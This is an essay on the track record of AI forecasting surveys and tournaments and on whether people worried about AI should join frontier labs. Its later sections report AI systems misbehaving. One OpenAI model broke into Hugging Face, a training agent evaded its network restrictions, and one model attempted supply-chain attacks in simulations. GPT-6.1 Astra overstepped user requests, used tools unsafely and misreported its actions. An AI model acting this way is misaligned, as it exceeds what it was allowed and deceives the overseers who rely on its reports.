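Psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists forecasting in their own subject were hardly more accurate than well-read outsiders.

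Some people forecast well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate in later years, so luck cannot be the whole explanation. But they come from a group that volunteered, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, and tournament questions are much more clearly defined than most real problems. Their record is also mainly in forecasting politics and economics a year or two ahead, which is quite different from forecasting AI in 2050.

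Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and also like older predictions that had already failed. In both groups, the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warn that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, gave a median of 2040, which was close to 25 years away. But the pattern does not always hold, since the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away. Because human-level AI had not arrived, Armstrong and Sotala could mostly compare dates only with other dates, and similar dates don't show that experts and non-experts had equally good reasons for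 them.

Experience improves forecasts when people find out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Formal models have not solved this problem. Grace and colleagues list several with median dates ranging from 2052, for a model based on comparisons with biological brains, to after 3000, for one based on counting the insights AI still needs.

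### How the question changes the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents as a group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they filled in years, and 34 years away when they filled in probabilities. The survey assigned the two versions at random, so both groups should have known equally much about AI. If Maria, the invented doctoral student, thinks AGI has even odds of arriving within ten years, she should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance that it arrives within ten years. Many respondents evidently would have given a lower probability. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same pattern.

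The two formats gave HLMI dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the date moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement was still real, because even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The choice of event matters even more. In 2023, respondents predicted full automation of labour about 70 years later than HLMI, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If a respondent thinks machine translation covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. This method gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

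Many researchers probably have no settled forecast and work out a date when asked, so the question's wording influences what they think about first. This would explain why their answers to the two versions are inconsistent. It is a good reason not to rely on any single published year, though it is less of a problem when comparing surveys that use the same wording. It does not show that researchers are worse at forecasting than other people, since few outsiders have answered both versions.

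### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave people far more time, running from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The specialists typically worked on these dangers in universities, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so the AI experts among them did not necessarily build AI.

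Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions separately, and afterwards in mixed groups, revising their forecasts throughout. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the project. The institute paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It couldn't wait until dates as distant as 2100 to check accuracy, so for those it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants who best predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

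Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians for AI, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
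| Extinction from AI by 2100, among those who also answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers expected the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement. Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions, because the results were less likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

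Participants had more mundane explanations. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one complained that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads. Slow discussion may have made persuasion harder, but it cannot be the main reason the disagreement persisted, because the institute's smaller 2023 project included regular video calls and its sceptics and worried participants still disagreed widely at the end.

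The experts were an unusual group as well. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and one commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not measure the effect of AI knowledge on forecasts. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which knowledge of neural networks would not explain but a general sense that the world is fragile might.

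### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the largest surprises. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

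| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% chance of the actual result | 21.4% | Higher score than expected |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher score than expected |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher score than expected |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
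| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The experts were closer, assigning an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. This is the tournament's best evidence that knowing a field helps people forecast it.

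Specialists may simply be optimistic about whatever technology they study, which would make their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly. On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and that made them less accurate. The four AI results are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because one run of rapid progress in language models would produce all of them.

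Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not occur. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

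### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(*p* − *o*)²

so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Some studies add the same amount for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.

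The domain experts put the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8.6%. It happened, so the outcome *o* is 1, and their score is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. The superforecasters said 2.3%, which gives (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either group.

If AI had not won gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.001. Compared with the experts' forecast, the superforecasters' lower one could therefore improve their score very little but worsen it by 0.119. It was still the better forecast beforehand if the true chance of gold was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two groups' forecasts.

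The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, they should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is smallest when they report what they believe.

One score cannot show who is the better forecaster, because unlikely things sometimes happen. An event with an 8.6% chance happens about once in twelve tries. Scores become informative when averaged over many questions, preferably unrelated ones. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives average scores for pooled forecasts in earlier tournaments of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters.

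### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. Every month they answer questions about AI whose results can be checked. In the first three rounds, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

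LEAP tests whether building AI helps people forecast it more directly than the XPT did, because it separates people who work on the technology from people who study its effects. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar forecasts, and the differences were small and rarely significant. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP may miss an effect of working inside a frontier laboratory, where staff see unreleased models.

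Some of the paper's results are easy to misread. An early version reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert could be nearly certain that 23% would choose it, so the figure is a predicted share of votes, not a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

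The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about METR's time horizons. foxphilip explains the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which that chance equals a chosen level. A model with a three-hour horizon at 80% success completes four out of five tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

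When the round opened, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports what each group expected:

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year a model reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year from then on, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, earlier than any of the three groups forecast.

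The superforecasters were now slightly less wrong than the experts, the reverse of the XPT. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 also rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice the experts' rise of 0.20. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters had given AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2047 if that happens, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The 2022 definition of AGI was more demanding, which explains part of the change but probably not all of it. The superforecasters seem to have caught up with the experts by watching the same public results.

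### Named tasks and the Millennium Prize

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Researchers gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself.

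Those two dates now look too late. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with little supervision, so the company could very likely have managed either task by then.

Grace and colleagues drew four tasks on a separate scale running beyond 2100 because their forecast dates were so late. The tasks were wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable mathematical theorems and solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved when the researchers answered the survey.

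AI has since done both mathematical tasks, with proofs on two Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes and, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis. Whether it has done the machine-learning paper task depends on the standard used, since some AI-written papers passed review at a workshop and expert reviewers rejected others. Progress in mathematics has little bearing on whether a robot can wire a house.

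LEAP's experts had much more recent evidence when they considered the Millennium problems in August and September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar odds. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed about fourteen months later.

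Panellists who gave low odds often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. One specialist thought current systems were unable "to do this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Those who gave high odds cited the Olympiad results, the ability of computers to check proofs, and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The optimists were right about what AI could do, though the two proofs came from DeepMind's competitors.

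Some low odds rested on the prize's waiting period. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, so a forecaster who took the question to require an award could answer close to zero for 2027 while expecting a proof at any moment. On that reading, the Riemann hypothesis could not count before late 2028. The waiting period makes the median of 20% for 2030 harder to excuse, because an early proof would still have had time to qualify.

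### Misses in both directions

People who forecast AI have also expected too much. Müller and Bostrom report that in a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 17% said it would take 20 years to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human, and another 19% said 50. Both periods have passed without such a machine. By contrast, at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

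Researchers in 2016 seem to have expected AI to do particular tasks too soon. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer survey. This is weaker evidence than a missed deadline, because the curves fitted to the answers start on the day of the survey and so always give a future date, even if AI can already do the task. The 2023 survey gave a future date for writing a good school essay, a year after ChatGPT's release.

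Running an AI company doesn't prevent forecasting errors either. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI did not do so by the standard of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic effects.

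Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with clear right answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives another example. The median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasts that expected progress too soon have more often been about machines, money and industry, or AI that can do everything.

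An acceleration in AI progress plausibly caused the benchmark misses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Laboratories could train these models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in mathematics and programming. Anyone who extended the 2022 trend would have forecast too low, even if their reasoning was sound. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, forecasters who now raise all their estimates because of the mathematics results could overestimate progress in the rest of the economy.

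### Why these records say little about extinction

In the XPT, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants with the best short-term records included both people who feared extinction and people who dismissed it.

One reason is that the two camps mostly agreed about the near future. If a worried expert and a sceptical superforecaster give the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

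Test scores also bear on only one part of a risk estimate. Maria puts the chance of AGI this century at 50% and the chance that it would end in catastrophe at 20%, so her risk estimate is 10%. A colleague agrees about AGI but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, for an estimate of 0.5%. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, both raise the chance of AGI to 90%, which brings Maria's estimate to 18% and her colleague's to 0.9%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of twenty, because the proof gives them no evidence about whether people could control such a system, or whether it could kill everyone if they couldn't.

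The XPT's figures show the same pattern. The superforecasters who answered the later survey gave extinction from AI a 0.225% chance, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. They underestimated how fast AI would progress, so they may have reason to raise their estimates. But even if they had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would have risen only to 1%, half of what the AI experts gave without assuming AGI.

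The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance will beat one who gave it 3% by less than 0.001 on the Brier score. Survival is 99.6% likely under the first forecast and 97% likely under the second, so it would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for a new generation of tournaments because debates about the distant future tend to stall without a reliable way to weigh competing claims.

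Reciprocal scoring is one attempt at a substitute. It rates forecasters on how well they predict other participants' answers, which doesn't show whether their own forecasts are right. In the XPT it favoured the sceptics. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, which may only show that they belong to a small community and have often discussed these questions.

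Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding records gave higher risks from AI than the typical superforecaster. One of them was Samotsvety, a small group whose members estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. A takeover need not mean extinction, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.38%, but the difference is very large for people who share a reputation for accuracy.

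More of the XPT's questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction, which the results so far cannot show.

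## Should people worried about AI join the field?

People who worry about AI have to choose careers without knowing whose forecasts are right. If they join the field, they may be able to make AI safer. But they may also help build the systems they fear, and their colleagues and incentives could change their minds for bad reasons.

Two people who thought AI companies were taking grave risks made opposite choices about working at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined in November 2025. He works on the constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. Carlsmith gives AI at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. He joined because he thought Anthropic might be where he could help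 most. Jacob Coxon, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

The fullest career advice on the question is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their work. The article recommends some jobs that aim directly at preventing a catastrophe, such as alignment research, protecting models from theft and writing the rules for releasing them. It advises against most other jobs, from building larger models to marketing, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. 80,000 Hours revised the article substantially in August 2024, and Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post with the same title that the previous year's events had made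 the organisation more concerned about such jobs. The article discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the organisation's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

### Access to models

Some safety research requires the strongest models and a lot of computing power. Frontier laboratories have both, and they employ the people who would have to put any new safety method into practice.

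People inside AI companies can have far more access to models than outsiders do. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased research prototype. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that outsiders had never been able to test it, and that after the incident OpenAI shut it down, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access. Only someone working at OpenAI could have tried to prevent that behaviour during training.

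But outsiders sometimes notice problems first. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to attempt unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. 80,000 Hours says that government institutes, non-profits and universities now offer many more safety jobs than before.

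The safety leaders who gave their timelines in February 2026 also named their three priorities for more resources in the field. Only 15% included technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14 options, below advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. They broadly agreed that the field is short of talent more than money, so they want more people, but perhaps not mainly more researchers in laboratories. The case for a laboratory job is therefore strongest for work that outsiders can't do, such as changing how a company trains its models or securing its computers.

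### Influence from inside

Worried employees might also influence a company's decisions. 80,000 Hours suggests that they can be part of the company's "conscience" by objecting to harmful plans, but does not think this should be a main reason to take a job. Employees who argue badly for caution may make it look foolish. Colleagues also listen more to people who are very good at their jobs.

Employees have limited formal power. Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, safety advisers make recommendations and the company's leaders make the final decisions. OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Another company's decision could therefore undo a safeguard that advisers had persuaded OpenAI's leaders to adopt.

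80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives three examples of OpenAI staff using their influence. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led it to make clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Leung and Kokotajlo had this influence after leaving OpenAI, so the examples support taking a laboratory job for the experience and reputation it brings, but they are weaker evidence that employees can change a company while they work there.

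Leaving may also have changed OpenAI. In 2021 seven employees left, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety precautions to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced the other two. If so, the seven may have done more for OpenAI's safety rules by competing with it than they could have by staying. But they added another strong company to the race, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have written such a policy anyway.

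### The OpenAI board crisis and the safety resignations

In autumn 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman regained control and replaced the board. During the dispute, he appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the non-profit's mission would not have bound them.

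Employees acting together had enormous influence, but they used it against the board, which was supposed to hold the company to its mission. They may have been loyal to Altman, worried about the value of their shares, or convinced that the board was wrong. A few more employees worried about AI would probably have made little difference against a threat from so many colleagues, but we can't be sure without a similar dispute at a company whose staff held different views.

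In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned. The company had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to the team's work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Those who left complained that they lacked support, and the team reportedly had not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

This is fairly strong evidence that those employees failed to get what they wanted from inside. It is weaker evidence that resigning was a mistake, because the team might still have lacked the resources if they had stayed. Their departures also informed outsiders, and 80,000 Hours treats them as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many people had thought. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and it stopped only after a public outcry. Before then,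 outsiders could not safely assume that former employees who stayed silent had no complaints.

### The employee letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. A copy of that day's list of signers has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). A day later, Nolan put the total above 1,200.

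A remarkable number of employees of rival companies signed the same text. Several bosses signed it too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the statement did not ask any company to slow down. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with sympathetic posts. The Decoder notes that the signers don't agree with each other. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about automated AI research was widespread inside the companies, but poor evidence that staff had forced their employers to do anything. Almost a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that some thought it risky to sign even a statement that their leaders supported.

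On 12 September, Amodei called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call. Altman also promised outside evaluators, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to speak out. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter, and the break-in could have caused both the letter and the executives' later statements. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The laboratories also faced outside pressure from the lead sponsors of three state AI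 safety laws, who called on them to work together to pace development in a 4 September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

The letter's request to the government has had little visible success. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying "negative forces" were raising concerns they shouldn't, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 18 November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that still nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

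A letter asking employers to give up something valuable is a harder test of employees' influence. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on how AI could be used. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, both companies were reportedly negotiating the kind of arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The terms they eventually agreed to would be better evidence of their employees' influence than a statement their leaders could sign without giving anything up.

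### The model OpenAI shelved

The case that looks most like a success for safety staff came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Jain said it was difficult to make a model persistent without also making it overstep its limits.

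OpenAI accepted a commercial cost after its safety team tested a model and found problems, which counts in favour of working on such a team. Without those tests, the company might well have released the model. But the decision does not show how much depended on who ran the tests. Any competent tester might have found the same faults, and OpenAI's leaders might have acted on them for other reasons.

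Those reasons were unusually strong that month. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not go public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is dangerous, and it is also a bad product. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had argued two weeks earlier that the market punishes such models and that companies face heavy legal liability for damaging cyberattacks, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

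OpenAI had handled GPT-6 Astra differently a few weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety rules, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the critical level and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against misuse. So OpenAI released a model that was very good at hacking and held back one that disobeyed its users. This fits Sacks's commercial explanation, but also the view that OpenAI had found adequate protections against misuse for hacking and not yet against disobedience.

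The company also plans to find out what went wrong with the second model and keep refining the underlying system for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

A company could provide much better evidence by publishing every recommendation its safety staff made about a release, together with what its leaders decided. If leaders accepted "don't release" as often when it would lose the company a lot of money as when it would lose little, the staff would have real influence. A single shelved model can't show this, because outsiders hear about the recommendations that leaders accept but seldom about those they reject.

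### The replacement argument

Some people argue that a worried person does no harm by taking a job at an AI lab, because someone less careful would otherwise take it. This argument depends heavily on what happens to the other candidate.

Suppose a laboratory offers Maria, the invented doctoral student, an engineering job. Over a year, her work would speed up AI enough to add 10 points of risk (on an arbitrary scale), while her caution would remove 4, for a net increase of 6. The next candidate, Tom, is a slightly weaker engineer but much less careful. He would add 9 points and remove 1, for a net increase of 8.

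If Tom gives up on AI when Maria gets the job, risk falls by 2 points compared with what it would otherwise have been. But he may get a similar job at another laboratory, or the same company may hire them both. Let *r* be the probability that Maria's acceptance keeps Tom out of this kind of work altogether. Then the expected effect of her taking the job is

6 − 8*r*

which is negative, meaning that she reduces risk, only if *r* is above 75%. At 50%, she adds 2 points. If the laboratories are hiring every good engineer they can find, *r* is close to zero and she adds nearly all of her 6.

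Maria also has to consider what she would do instead. She might work for an outside testing group and remove 1 more point of risk there than the person who would otherwise get that job. The laboratory job is then better only if *r* is above 87.5%.

80,000 Hours thinks the replacement argument is fairly weak. High salaries and quick hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, which makes *r* low. A job offer also suggests the applicant would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. Many people also think it is wrong to do harmful work even if someone else would certainly do it.

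The argument that someone else would take the job anyway also makes safety jobs look less valuable. If Maria would remove 10 points of risk as a safety researcher and the next candidate would remove 8, her contribution may be only 2 points. People who use this argument to excuse taking a harmful job should also apply it when they estimate the value of a good one.

In a related argument, an anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours says that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021. One more person would therefore increase the number by only one part in 6,000, while the safety benefits of what that person learned could be much larger. But a small share of a very large harm can still be large. If those 6,000 people together raised the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, an equal share for each person would be a 1 in 60,000 chance of extinction, or about 130,000 expected deaths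 among the 8 billion people alive. The adviser may still be right that the benefits are greater, but the size of the field isn't enough to show that.

People also make the replacement argument about whole companies. Carlsmith thinks the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic. He believes a company at the frontier can do useful things that others can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of any it finds. He is not certain that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and says that a particular job could be worth doing even at a company that does more harm than good. Critics can reply that every company at the frontier has a reason to see itself as the careful one.

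### Speeding up the technology

The most serious objection to joining an AI laboratory is that most jobs there help build more powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very strong and recommends avoiding work that mainly accelerates progress, though it allows exceptions. Some people it mentions allow no exceptions because they think nobody should speed up AI without a plan to make it safe.

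Safety research can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, but it also made language models much more useful, and so more attractive to investors. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

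It is hard to predict which jobs will speed up AI progress most. In 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that refining a model after its main training generally matters less than building larger ones. But the reasoning models that appeared soon afterwards, around the time progress sped up, came from this later training. Anyone who took a job refining models in 2024 because it seemed relatively harmless may have worked on one of the main causes of faster progress.

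In reply, some people argue that slowing down now could be dangerous later. If companies delay their research while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, they could later use all those chips at once, and AI might improve too fast for anyone to adapt. OpenAI has used a similar argument for releasing its models early. 80,000 Hours points out that this is hard to reconcile with Altman's own efforts to increase the supply of computing power. The argument is also at least as good a reason to limit chips as to join a laboratory.

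One more engineer may matter less now that AI does part of the labs' research, or may matter more because each person now directs many AI agents. The answer would substantially affect the speed argument, but only the companies have the data to tell.

### Lending a company credibility

When a respected critic of AI takes a job at an AI company, outsiders may conclude that the company is safe. Carlsmith thought his decision to join Anthropic might have this effect, and he published a long explanation of it partly to prevent that. He wrote that Anthropic might play an important role in humanity's extinction, and that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, though he felt more comfortable joining it than he would have felt joining some of its competitors.

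His candour helps people who read the explanation, but most people will hear only that he joined. One reader replied that many Anthropic employees seem to hold views like his, but that these views do not appear to guide the company's lobbying. If that is right, having worried staff could make Anthropic look more cautious than it is in its political activity.

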